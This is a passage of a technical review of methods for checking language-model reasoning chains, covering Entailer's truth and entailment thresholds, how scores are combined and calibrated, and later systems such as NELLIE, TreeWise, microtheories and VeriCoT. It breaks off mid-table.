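The premises about leaves, cooking and strawberries are all acceptable as general statements, so even a perfect fact-checker would not reject them. The mistake is in how the premises connect to the conclusion.

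In the cooking example, Entailer reasons backward from a need to one way of meeting it. Tafjord and colleagues call this an incorrect abductive inference. Abduction means inferring an explanation from an observation, such as inferring from a wet street that it has rained. This is often sensible, but a street can be wet for other reasons, and an electric stove can cook food without a fire.

The strawberry example fails in the same way as the earlier one about penguins. Most fruits have their seeds inside, but a strawberry's are on the outside. Most people would accept the same argument about an apple, so this kind of mistake is hard to spot without knowing the exception.

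In a near-tautology, one premise almost repeats the conclusion. One of Entailer's chains for a right answer has much the same form. Its conclusion is that cracking open shells is one way for an animal to hunt. One premise is almost the same sentence, with "catch prey" in place of "hunt", and the other is that catching prey counts as hunting. When a conclusion is false, a premise that almost repeats it is usually false too. A perfect fact-checker could reject that premise, but doing so would amount to answering the original question. Entailer's own truth check will probably score both sentences alike, so it is unlikely to catch the error. The entailment check doesn't help either, since a statement follows from a near-copy of itself.

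Near-tautologies, in which a premise almost repeats the option it supports, can also lead to wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, the model gives the right option a direct score of 0.95 and a wrong option 0.80, so direct answering would choose the right one. The wrong option's chain has a premise that almost repeats it, also with a score of 0.80, and its other two scores are both 0.99. Its proof score is 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.784. The right option has a more informative chain with three scores of 0.92, which multiply to only 0.779, so the method chooses the wrong option.

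NELLIE's proofs have to end in facts from a collection that people wrote, but Weir and colleagues found that it could still prove false statements from true ones. In one proof, it concluded that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm ecosystems. Another proof, for the claim that you need light to cut wood with a saw, used the premise "saw requires light". NELLIE supported that premise with the fact that seeing requires light, treating the tool's name as the past tense of "see".

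The same kind of mistake can produce a right answer. Asked whether plants are the source of turkeys, tomatoes, cows or chickens, Entailer chose tomatoes because plants are the source of food and tomatoes are a kind of food. Chickens are also a kind of food, so the argument supports the wrong options equally well, though a reader who already knew the answer might not notice.

### How often the checks fail

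Dalvi Mishra and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis with TeachMe, which uses Entailer's model. Before it received any feedback, TeachMe was slightly less accurate when it answered through chains than when it answered directly. The team names errors by the truth check and the entailment check as a primary cause, especially the entailment check accepting bad steps.

Their analysis of 50 questions that TeachMe got wrong after feedback seems at first to point elsewhere:

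- On 12 questions, TeachMe's memory didn't contain the necessary fact.
- On 27, the memory contained the fact but the search failed to find it.
- On six, TeachMe found the fact but wrote a bad proof for the right answer or ignored the fact.
- On five, TeachMe wrote a good proof for the right answer, but another option's proof scored higher.

The checks probably failed on most of the 50 questions, including those where a missing fact was the more obvious problem. Unless the question is faulty, a chain for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or an invalid step that the checks accepted. Only the last group looks like a failure of the checks, because the categories explain why the right answer lost, not why a wrong answer won.

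The scores can also change for irrelevant reasons. When asked what uses gills to breathe water, TeachMe originally answered "salmon", though a bad proof for "penguins" scored almost as high. After users had taught it facts about other topics, it retrieved the sentence "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate." Adding this unrelated sentence to the input changed the scores enough that "penguins" came out highest.

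A reader might catch mistakes that the checks miss. The only evidence comes from TeachMe's small experiment, in which eight users made about 108 corrections in total. Users reported a false fact in 12% of these corrections and bad reasoning in only 5%. The most common correction, at 37%, was to give TeachMe a new fact to use. Users may have rarely noticed invalid steps, or they may have noticed them but found that supplying a fact was a quicker way to get the right answer.

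### Disagreement about what follows

People often disagree about whether a step is valid. Clark and colleagues give an example in which the premises are that plutonium is radioactive and not fissile, and the conclusion is that it is dangerous. Some people would accept this step, and others would want a further premise that radioactive things are dangerous.

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* that the crowdworkers who labelled Entailer's steps agreed with one another 70% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the instructions, which asked in general terms whether the reasoning was wrong.

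This makes the 70% figure from the 2022 rating study less certain. The six annotators also had to decide for themselves what "clearly follow" meant, so a stricter group might have given a much lower figure. The comparison with Macaw is more reliable, because the same people judged both systems.

Weir and colleagues wrote much stricter guidelines for their 2024 study. For instance, a step needs at least 4 out of 5 to pass, and it can score at most 2 if one of its premises essentially restates the conclusion. Four of the researchers labeled about 1,000 steps that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written, and agreed with one another 79% of the time. Only 27% passed. The low pass rate doesn't mean that those models reason worse than Entailer, since the sample included arguments for wrong answers and no check had removed the bad ones.

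The researchers also tested how well Entailer's model could identify good steps by this standard. On science questions, only 45% of the steps it accepted were good, and it accepted 68% of the good ones. If the test used only its entailment score, the 45% may somewhat understate how well Entailer does, because steps with false premises also fail the guidelines, and its separate truth check might have caught those. Still, the result fits the other evidence that its entailment check accepts too many bad arguments.

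### Later ratings of whole trees

Weir and colleagues inspected 50 of NELLIE's trees for correct answers and found 39 (78%) fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had one incomplete step. This is arguably better than Entailer's 70%, because it covers whole trees, which can have several steps. But the researchers judged their own system by their own standard, and with a sample of only 50, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%.

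Ratings from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The 2024 study did rate whole trees, but with GPT-4 as the judge, which scored each step according to the new guidelines. Each tree got the score of its weakest step. TreeWise, NELLIE's successor, scored 75.2 on questions from EntailmentBank, and an otherwise identical version that used older models to filter its steps scored 71.6.

These scores are less trustworthy than human ratings. GPT-4's judgments of single steps had a correlation with people's of 0.61 on science questions and 0.44 on questions about Wikipedia articles. Weir and colleagues had also trained TreeWise's filters to imitate GPT-4's judgments, so TreeWise's score may be higher partly because it had learned to choose the kinds of steps GPT-4 prefers, whether or not a person would find them more convincing.

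## Setting the truth threshold and combining the scores

Tafjord and colleagues discard any premise or step that scores below 0.5 and multiply the scores of those that remain. These two choices largely determine which chains the system selects. Both are sensible defaults, but the researchers did not compare either with an alternative.

### Why 0.5?

Entailer was trained to output only "true" or "false" when it scores a premise, so the probabilities of the two words should add up to almost 1. The threshold of 0.5 is therefore the point where "true" becomes more likely than "false", which fits the paper's yes/no definition of belief.

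Tafjord and colleagues do not report tuning the truth threshold of 0.5 or give results for any other value. They also use 0.5 for the entailment score, although the two checks could have different thresholds.

When proofs have only one step, raising the threshold can change the answer only if the winning chain scored below the new threshold. For example, suppose the new threshold is 0.9 and the winning chain's product is at least 0.9. Each of its scores must also be at least 0.9, because no score can exceed 1, so the chain survives and still wins. Deeper searches are less predictable, because the program might discard a premise with a direct score of 0.85 that its own proof would have raised to 0.95. The paper doesn't give the distribution of winning scores, so we can't tell how many answers would change.

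### No test without the truth check

The paper also doesn't report Entailer's accuracy without the truth check. Tafjord and colleagues argued that unchecked explanations "would necessarily be worse" but confirmed this only on a sample.

Their argument is about the quality of explanations and may not hold for accuracy. The truth check sometimes rejects a true premise, which may remove the only chain supporting the right answer. The check improves accuracy only if it weakens support for wrong answers more than for right ones. This is likely, but nobody has measured the size of the benefit.

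It would help to run an experiment in which the program stops discarding premises but still multiplies by their direct scores. This might change few answers, because a one-step chain with a premise that scores 0.3 can score at most 0.3, and would rank below any chain with a higher score. With one-step proofs, the answer could change only if no option had a chain that scored at least 0.5.

In the other experiment, the program would ignore the direct scores and rank chains by their entailment scores alone. This would probably hurt performance much more, because the model can write a valid argument from false premises for almost any option, as it did for the six-legged rabbit. Comparing the two results would show whether the truth check helps mainly by removing premises or by ranking the chains that remain.

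The cut-off may not be essential. REFLEX keeps statements that the model judges false, yet it was about as accurate as Entailer on OBQA. However, the two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to replace a direct test.

### When the product is a probability

If a step has n premises and the threshold is t, its score can be as low as t^(n+1), because the program multiplies n direct scores and one entailment score. With two premises, the lowest passing score is 0.5³ = 0.125 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.9³ = 0.729 at a threshold of 0.9. Extra levels of reasoning don't reduce this minimum, because the program keeps a lower step only if that step raises the score above it.

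Entailer sets no minimum score for the finished proof. A chain with a score of 0.125 can therefore win if no other option has a surviving chain, even though a score that low seems to indicate serious doubt.

The product is the probability that both premises are true and the step is valid, but only if each score is an accurate probability and the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. Under these conditions, three scores of 0.9 give a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729.

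If the errors may not be independent, the probability that the whole chain is sound can be as low as 70% or as high as 90%. Each of the three parts has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors never occur together, at least one part is wrong 30% of the time, which leaves the chain sound 70% of the time. If they always occur together, the chain is sound 90% of the time. The table shows these limits for chains with three equal scores.

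| Each score | Lowest possible probability | Product | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.99 |

The errors in a real chain probably partly overlap, because the same model produces all three scores and one misunderstanding can inflate several of them. If so, the product is somewhat too low.

A true hypothesis can have a bad argument, so even a correct product would not be the probability that the hypothesis is true. A score of 0.3 might mean only that the model wrote poor premises. Entailer only has to rank the options, and a score can do this well without being an accurate probability.

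Multiplication causes more trouble when there are many factors. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that multiplies a confidence for every token (a word or part of a word) in a long answer. Its scores fell towards zero whether or not the answer was right. If every token had a confidence of 0.99, an answer of 286 tokens, the average length on the paper's easiest arithmetic test, would score 0.06. Entailer largely avoids this problem because it brings in more factors only when doing so raises the score.

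### Product or minimum?

NELLIE keeps the 0.5 cut-off for premises and steps but scores a chain by its weakest part, a rule Weir and colleagues took from an earlier prover, NLProlog. NELLIE's premise scores partly measure how well a sentence matches a stored fact, but we can still compare the two rules on the same numbers.

| Chain | Scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight doubt about every part | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.770 | 0.90 |
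| Doubt about one part | 0.99, 0.99, 0.85 | 0.833 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the chain with one doubtful part higher, while taking the minimum ranks the chain with slight doubts throughout higher. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so it is the same for a chain with three scores of 0.90 as for one with scores of 0.90, 1 and 1.

The minimum also penalizes long chains less than the product does. If we add ten more parts with scores of 0.90 to the first chain, its minimum stays at 0.90 but its product falls to 0.268. This suits NELLIE, which may need up to five levels of reasoning to reach facts in its collection. Under the product rule, NELLIE would tend to prefer whichever answer was closest to a stored fact.

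The minimum is the highest probability that the scores allow, so it is the better estimate if errors nearly always occur together. The product is better if errors are nearly independent. Neither paper's main experiments compare the two rules, so they don't show which is better.

Switching Entailer to the minimum would also change how its trees grow. Three equal scores would need to exceed only 0.60, instead of 0.843, to replace a direct score of 0.60. The program would therefore keep many more lower steps, including bad ones that the model scores too highly.

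### Why raw scores mislead

Both rules treat a score of 0.90 as only slightly worse than 0.99. But Kassner and colleagues found that the raw scores from Entailer's model were highly skewed towards 0 and 1. If most true statements score above 0.99, a score of 0.90 may indicate real doubt.

For REFLEX, they therefore replaced each raw confidence c with:

e^(k(c − 1))

A confidence of 1 stays at 1 and lower confidences fall, more steeply for larger k. They tuned k in 2023 on EntailmentBank's development questions and settled on 9 for statements and 36 for entailment rules.

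| Raw confidence | Statement (k = 9) | Entailment rule (k = 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.698 |
| 0.95 | 0.638 | 0.165 |
| 0.90 | 0.407 | 0.027 |

They then multiplied the scores for entailment rules by a weight of 1.02, which turns 0.698 into 0.712. They did this to balance the different kinds of confidence, because REFLEX has to weigh statements against rules when they conflict.

Rescaling keeps statements in the same order, so it can't fix a case where a false statement scores higher than a true one. But it can change which chain wins. Suppose one chain has two premises that each score 0.99 and an entailment score of 0.95. Another has premises that score 0.93 and 0.99 and an entailment score of 0.99. The raw products are 0.931 and 0.911, so the first chain wins. If Entailer multiplied the rescaled scores instead, the products would be 0.138 and 0.340, and the second chain would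 win.

The order changes because the larger k makes doubt about a step count four times as much as the same doubt about a premise. The extra weight seems reasonable, given the evidence that Entailer's entailment check accepts too many bad steps. We shouldn't read too much into the exact values, though, because Kassner and colleagues tuned them together with several other settings.

The skew also affects how much the choice of threshold matters. If few premises score between 0.5 and 0.9, moving the threshold between those values will change few decisions about premises.

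### Strictness and coverage

A higher threshold lets fewer false premises through, but it also removes more true ones and leaves more questions without a chain. The losses compound because every part of a step has to pass. Suppose each part of a good step passes 90% of the time, independently of the others. A step with two premises has three parts, so it survives 73% of the time. If a stricter threshold reduces the pass rate for each part to 70%, the step survives only 34% of the time.

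If the model writes six good sets of premises for a hypothesis, the chance that at least one survives the stricter threshold is 92%. But Entailer writes only one set for each statement below the original hypothesis, so a stricter threshold would also produce shallower trees.

Strict requirements can keep a system from finding a proof of the correct answer. Weir and colleagues examined 136 of NELLIE's wrong answers on EntailmentBank questions, and the most common problem was that it had found no proof of the correct option. This happened even though NELLIE can search for up to 180 seconds per option and considers about 100 sets of premises each time it breaks a statement down. The 0.5 threshold is only one of several reasons it finds no proof, because its proofs must also end in stored facts.

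A missing chain is especially harmful when the system has to choose an answer, because the right option loses to any wrong one with a surviving chain. A system that could decline to answer would avoid some of these mistakes, and might reasonably use a higher threshold. It could also fall back on direct answering, but those answers would lack a supporting chain.

Raising the threshold does little to exclude false beliefs that the model holds confidently. If the model gives the claim about desert plants a score of 0.99, the claim passes even a threshold of 0.95.

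### Choosing a value

To choose a threshold, researchers could run the generator on questions not used in training and ask people to label its premises as true or false. The sample should include premises for both right and wrong options, since the filter has to judge both. Entailer's 7,013 crowdsourced premise labels are unsuitable because the model was trained on them and they all come from arguments for wrong answers.

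The researchers would then count how many premises pass at each threshold. The table shows invented results for 700 true premises and 300 false ones.

| Threshold | True premises kept | False premises kept | Share of kept premises that are true | Chance that two true premises both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 665 | 90 | 88% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 630 | 60 | 91% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 560 | 30 | 95% | 64% |
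| 0.99 | 350 | 6 | 98% | 25% |

The last column assumes that the two premises pass independently.

The best threshold depends on how bad it is to keep a false premise compared with losing a true one. If the two are equally bad, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 isn't worthwhile, because it removes 30 false premises but loses 35 true ones. If keeping a false premise is three times as bad, 0.90 is the best of the four values, since raising it to 0.99 would remove 24 more false premises but lose 210 more true ones.

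If the scores were accurate probabilities, researchers could calculate the best threshold without this table. It would be r/(r + 1) when accepting a false premise is r times as bad as rejecting a true one. That is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.75 when accepting a false premise is three times as bad. In the invented data, 0.90 works better than a threshold near 0.75 because the scores are too high. For example, only 70% of the premises that score between 0.70 and 0.90 are true.

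Counting premises isn't enough, because a false premise does no harm if another chain scores higher, and a rejected true premise may have a good replacement. The researchers should also measure accuracy and the share of questions with a chain, then report both on a separate test set. They could choose a threshold for the entailment score in the same way.

### Are true/false probabilities accurate?

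Scores are calibrated if they match how often statements are true, so that about 90% of statements with a score of 0.9 are true. We can read the product of the scores as a probability only if they are calibrated. For a threshold to work, true statements mainly have to score higher than false ones, because researchers can move the threshold to allow for scores that are too high or too low.

Scores that are better calibrated can still be worse at separating true statements from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested several confidence measures on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. On the English statements, the raw probability of "true" differed from the actual share of true statements by about 35 percentage points on average. Dividing it by the combined probability of "true" and "false" reduced the gap to 24 points, and a true statement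 then outscored a false one 74% of the time, up from 62%. On the Thai statements, the adjusted scores had a gap of only 16 points, but a true statement outscored a false one just 63% of the time, so a threshold would work less well in Thai than in English.

Training a model to follow instructions often makes its true/false scores less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to compare models before and after this training. The average gap rose from 3 points to 11 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and from 4 points to 32 for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

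They also found that models gave an answer a "true" probability about 16 points higher, on average, when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from the user. For GPT-5.2, the gap was about 8 points. An increase of 16 points would raise a premise's score from 0.40 to 0.56, enough to pass Entailer's threshold. Entailer's model scores a premise as a bare statement outside any conversation, so it may not have this bias. A system that prompts a chat model to check its own premises could reduce the bias by presenting them as the user's text.

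Müller and colleagues report a more serious failure for long scientific answers. Many models gave nearly all their own answers a "true" probability close to 1, whether or not the answers were correct. Rescaling can't fix such scores because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers advise checking for this separation before setting a threshold on the scores. Entailer's premises are much shorter and simpler, so its scores may well be more informative.

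Agreement among ten sampled answers was the most reliable measure in their tests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also found that sampled answers gave well-calibrated confidence, but only for models without instruction training, and that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks this calibration. Müller and colleagues found good calibration even in instruction-trained models that reasoned at length, so the two papers differ on when agreement is reliable. Using it to check premises would also take a lot of compute, because the model would have to reason about each premise several times.

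None of these studies tested Entailer's model. Scores near 0 and 1 are calibrated only if they are almost always right. The model got about a quarter of OBQA questions wrong when it answered directly, so at least some of its extreme scores for answer hypotheses are probably overconfident. Its scores for premises may be better calibrated, since premises are often simpler statements. Comparing those scores with labelled premises from new questions would test this.

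## Later systems, 2022 to 2026: checks against documents and stricter tests of entailment

A confidence threshold can't remove false premises that the model rates as very likely true, and Entailer's entailment check often accepts steps that don't follow. Since 2022, researchers have checked premises against documents to catch false ones, and have defined entailment more strictly or translated steps into formal logic to catch invalid ones. Most of these systems still leave some decisions about truth to a language model.

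### NELLIE: every branch must end in a stored fact

Weir and colleagues first posted NELLIE in 2022 and revised it in 2024. It searches backward like a Prolog program, but a language model writes the rules during the search. Its proofs have to end in a collection of stored facts, which in the main tests was WorldTree, with about 9,000 science facts. To prove a hypothesis, NELLIE goes through four stages:

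1. The program retrieves up to 15 stored facts that resemble the hypothesis. If one of them entails the hypothesis, according to models trained to judge entailment, the branch ends there.
2. If none does, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters writes about 100 different pairs of premises.
3. Filters remove the bad pairs. Some of them judge whether a pair entails the hypothesis. A self-check modelled on Entailer's also removes any pair with a premise that the T5 model scores below 0.5 for truth.
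4. The program looks for a pair whose premises both follow from stored facts. If it finds none, it repeats the procedure on the premises of the surviving pairs.

In one proof, NELLIE starts from the hypothesis that particles move more rapidly as a block of iron melts. It splits this into two premises: a block of iron is an object, and the particles of a melting object move more rapidly. It then derives the second premise from a definition of melting and the premise that heat makes an object's particles move faster. It supports the premise about heat with a stored fact, that molecules move faster as the temperature of a substance increases. The match is loose because a pure substance stays at the same temperature while it melts. A true fact at the end of a branch may therefore not quite support the sentence above it.

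A model can easily write true premises that no stored fact supports. NELLIE reduces this problem by starting some premise pairs with a stored fact, so that only the other premise needs a proof. It also gives the model templates based on the corpus, such as "_ is a kind of _". Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points without these starting facts and by 1 to 1.5 points without the templates.

NELLIE and Entailer differ most in when they stop. Entailer can end a branch because the model is confident in a premise. NELLIE can reject a premise for a low truth score but never ends a branch because of a high one. According to the published algorithm, the self-check also applies to pairs that begin with a fact stored in the corpus, so NELLIE can discard a pair because the model wrongly judges that fact false.

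This stopping rule requires much more searching. Weir and colleagues estimate that Entailer tries at most a couple of dozen sets of premises, whereas NELLIE must try hundreds or thousands to find a proof that rests entirely on stored facts.

### How much depends on the corpus

NELLIE answered 71.4% of questions correctly on both EntailmentBank and WorldTree, within two percentage points of the larger Entailer model when the same researchers reran it. Requiring stored facts therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. However, the correct answers in both tests were meant to be supported by facts in WorldTree, so the conditions were favourable. Even so, NELLIE's most common failure was finding no proof of the correct option.

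OBQA was a harder test because WorldTree lacks many of the everyday facts that OBQA questions need, such as what a suit of armor is made of. When Weir and colleagues added a pool of common-knowledge facts to the corpus, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points, and the share of correct answers that NELLIE could prove rose by 9 to 12 points.

The dataset links one of these common-knowledge facts to each question, so the larger corpus contained a relevant fact for every test question. The gain shows that NELLIE can use missing facts when they are added to its corpus, but an ordinary reference work might not contain a relevant fact for every question and would probably help less.

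The NELLIE paper also provides some of the evidence on thresholds that the Entailer paper lacks. Weir and colleagues ran about 300 automated trials to choose several settings, and the entailment threshold was one of the two that mattered most. A low threshold let through too many bad proofs, and a high one left no proofs at all. The main text gives this threshold as 0.5, but an appendix gives 0.7 for the entailment classifiers.

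A reliable corpus doesn't prevent invalid steps, as in NELLIE's proof that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, so the system still needs a good entailment check.

### BaRDa: testing truth and validity separately

Clark and colleagues built BaRDa to measure a model's factual errors and reasoning errors separately, so that neither hides the other. It has 3,000 reasoning steps, containing 9,000 statements between their premises and conclusions. The labels for which statements are true and which steps are valid come from people, or from assuming that expert-written examples are correct. Because these labels don't depend on the model's own judgment, BaRDa can show when a model is confidently wrong, which Entailer's self-check can't do.

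Some steps came from EntailmentBank, some from Entailer's arguments for wrong answers, and the rest from GPT-3. The researchers prompted four models to judge each statement and each step. They also measured consistency, which is how often a model accepts a conclusion after accepting both the premises and the step. The table's last row, which is not from the paper, shows the scores of a hypothetical program that always answered "true" or "valid". All figures are percentages.

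| Model | Truth | Validity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (curie) | 74.1 | 63.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 80.6 | 78.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 79.2 | 93.1 |
| Always "yes" | 74.2 | 59.6 | 100 |

The smallest model, curie, was no better at judging truth than a program that always answers "true", yet it was the most consistent of the four. Clark and colleagues attribute its consistency to a tendency to accept every statement as true. The same tendency could undermine any method that relies on a model's self-consistency, because a model that accepts everything will pass every self-check.

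GPT-4's judgments of validity depended partly on whether the statements in a step were true. It often accepted invalid steps when every statement was true. It also accepted only 75.2% of valid steps when at least one statement was false, compared with 92.1% when all were true. In a backward search, rejecting these valid steps would do less harm than accepting invalid ones, since the truth check should reject steps with false premises anyway.

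We can use these figures to estimate how well GPT-4 would have performed as Entailer's judge. A two-premise step requires two judgments of truth and one of validity. If the errors were independent, GPT-4 would get all three right about 60% of the time (0.871 × 0.871 × 0.792). This estimate is rough because a real search would have a different mix of good and bad steps. It would probably also have more ambiguous steps, since BaRDa favoured crowdsourced examples on which the workers agreed. The models are all from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

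### A definition of a good step

BaRDa's labels rest on much the same loose definition of entailment as EntailmentBank. In their 2024 study of entailment, Weir and colleagues replaced it with more specific questions taken from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. Informal logicians often judge an argument by three criteria:

- Relevance: does the truth of the premise make a difference to the truth of the conclusion?
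- Acceptability: is the premise true, or at least one that the audience would accept?
- Sufficiency: do the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion?

The researchers added redundancy. A premise is redundant if the argument is just as strong without it. They rated each feature from 1 to 5 and used more than 30 rules to connect the ratings to a final sufficiency score.

In one of their examples, the conclusion is that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises are that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but the argument scores 2 out of 5. The premises don't show that erosion caused the widening, and the last one adds little.

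This kind of problem was common. Of the steps the researchers labelled, 49% had at least one irrelevant premise and 36% had a redundant one. Among the steps they also rated for truth, 28% had a false premise, so a truth check alone would miss many bad steps.

For science questions, the new guidelines use a single score to judge whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them, which BaRDa judges separately. A step with a clearly false premise can score at most 3, which is below the pass mark. This is useful for filtering proofs, and no argument for a wrong answer passed. But we can't tell from a failing score whether the model got a fact wrong or reasoned badly.

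The researchers left truth out of the ratings for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. They thought readers could not be expected to know details such as an actor's year of birth. Some arguments for wrong answers therefore passed, because they would have been good if their premises had been true.

### Training a stricter filter

People can't label every step during a search, so Weir and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same guidelines. Because GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to check hundreds of steps per question, they had it label about 24,000 steps for each type of question and then trained smaller models on those labels. The table shows how well several checkers identified good steps for science questions, judged against the human labels.

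| Checker | Accepted steps that were good | Good steps that were accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Entailer's model | 45% | 68% |
| GPT-4 with BaRDa's prompts | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with the new guidelines and examples | 55% | 90% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's labels | 68% | 57% |

RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, was the most selective. It rejected 43% of the good steps, but this matters less in a system that writes many alternatives for each hypothesis. About a third of the steps it accepted were still bad, which is a more serious problem. These percentages are imprecise because only 267 of the human-labelled steps came from science questions.

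GPT-4 did much better with the new guidelines than with BaRDa's prompts, partly because the guidelines match the standard used for the human labels. On the BaRDa dataset, BaRDa's prompts worked better. The results show that a model can follow a stricter definition of entailment when given one, but not that the definition is right for every purpose.

### TreeWise: adding forward steps

TreeWise, which Weir and colleagues introduced in the same paper, puts the new filters into a search based on NELLIE's. It can use ordinary Wikipedia passages as well as a tidy list of facts. For each hypothesis, it goes through these stages:

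1. The program retrieves passages and checks whether any of them entails the hypothesis. If one does, the branch ends.
2. It checks whether the hypothesis paraphrases one that it has already considered, to avoid repeating the search.
3. ChatGPT writes down conclusions that follow from the retrieved passages.
4. ChatGPT proposes about 40 sets of premises for the hypothesis, using those conclusions where they help.
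5. The program removes duplicate sets and filters out those that don't entail the hypothesis, then repeats the procedure on the remaining premises.

The third stage chains forward briefly within a backward search, starting from a few relevant passages. This makes the premises more likely to match something in the source.

The researchers compared TreeWise with an otherwise identical version that used older checkers. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each version answered correctly.

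| Questions | Source of facts | Older checkers | New checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | WorldTree | 72.8 | 79.2 |
| EntailmentBank | Wikipedia | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 46.1 | 51.3 |

The largest gain is about 22 questions out of 340. Accuracy rose in all three tests, so luck is a less likely explanation. With the new checker's better filtering, though, a simpler system that built its trees one step at a time became slightly less accurate on HotpotQA.

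This comparison included only systems that built trees, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have done better by answering directly. Entailer's model had already scored 79.4% on nearly the same EntailmentBank questions without building a proof, although it had been trained on other questions from that dataset.

TreeWise, like NELLIE, uses an outside source to determine which premises can end a branch. It has no separate step in which the model checks whether its own premises are true. However, its filters for science questions were trained on GPT-4's overall scores, which took the truth of the premises into account, so a language model's judgment of truth still affects which arguments are kept.

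### Microtheories: a corpus written by the model

A search that must end in a document fails if no document contains the necessary fact. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) filled such gaps with facts written by GPT-4. They call the result a microtheory, a short list of general statements that captures a model's knowledge of a topic.

They gave GPT-4 training questions on a topic and had it list facts that would help prove an answer. They then prompted it to remove statements about particular situations, such as "the man is running". Other programs removed paraphrases and any statement that another one entailed. For grade-school science, this reduced 20,561 statements to 8,722.

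To make a shorter list, the researchers ran TreeWise on the training questions and recorded which statements its proofs used. They tried three ways of choosing the best n statements:

- Keep the statements that appear in proofs for the most questions.
- Keep the set that fully supports a proof for as many questions as possible.
- Keep the set that covers the largest share of a proof, on average, for each question.

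Choosing by popularity can waste space. If two versions of Newton's second law each help with the same 20 questions, both will rank highly even though one would be enough. The other two methods avoid this by accounting for what each statement adds to the rest.

The researchers tested the microtheories on 249 new science questions, with Wikipedia as the main source. With Wikipedia alone, TreeWise could prove 84% of the correct answers, and its accuracy at choosing between the options was 69.2%. Adding GPT-4's full set of statements raised these figures to 92% and 78%, and about three-quarters of the facts in the proofs came from GPT-4. Adding a microtheory of 1,000 statements instead raised accuracy to 73%, but microtheories of 100 or 500 statements generally didn't help.

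The method worked less well for medical exam questions, where larger microtheories didn't clearly increase the share of provable answers. School science questions reuse the same principles, whereas medical questions often depend on a fact about one disease. The researchers estimated that it would take about 940 training questions in school science, and 8,950 in medicine, for a set of statements to include a key fact for 90% of new questions.

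### Who checks the new facts?

Weir and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to write statements "that you believe to be logical and true about the world", and they describe no separate truth check before the statements enter the corpus. They describe answers that rest on these statements as grounded in verifiable knowledge, but a TreeWise proof that ends in one of them rests on something a language model asserted, much as an Entailer proof does.

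Microtheories have an advantage over Entailer's beliefs because their statements exist before anyone asks a new question. An expert could read and correct a list of 1,000 statements once, and every later proof would draw on the corrected list. With Entailer, a reader sees a false belief only when it appears in an answer.

The researchers had two senior medical students rate 314 statements for their usefulness in an exam. Statements from the third selection method, which maximises average coverage, scored at least 4 out of 5 on average at every list size. Randomly chosen statements often averaged below 3.5. The scale penalised false statements but mainly measured relevance, so we can't tell from the scores how many statements were true.

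Some of the most-used medical statements also show why an expert should check the list. One, that "the man's history of long-term smoking" raises his risk of heart and lung disease, appeared in proofs for 34 training questions. The filter should have removed it because it describes a particular patient. In a proof about another patient, it could introduce a smoking history that patient doesn't have.

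### VeriCoT: translating the reasoning into logic

All the entailment checks described so far rely on a model's judgment of English sentences. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver instead. It starts from a chain of thought that a model has already written, rather than searching for an answer, and tries to work out what someone would have to accept for each step to follow.

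In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. A document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. One step in the chain of thought says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT checks it as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.
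2. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, checks whether this formula contradicts the formulas established so far or follows from them. Neither is the case, because they give Charlie's year of birth but no rule about ages.
3. The language model writes a premise that could fill the gap, using the question, the document or common sense. Here it writes that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth.
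4. The model translates the premise, and Z3 confirms that it is consistent with the earlier formulas and that the step now follows.

A step can fail because it contradicts something already established, because the model can't find suitable premises, or because the model can't translate it. In the third stage, as in one step of Entailer's search, the model starts with a statement and looks for premises that would entail it.

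### How often the formal check works

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles from ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ and tax-law questions from SARA. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passing chains | Correct answers, failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
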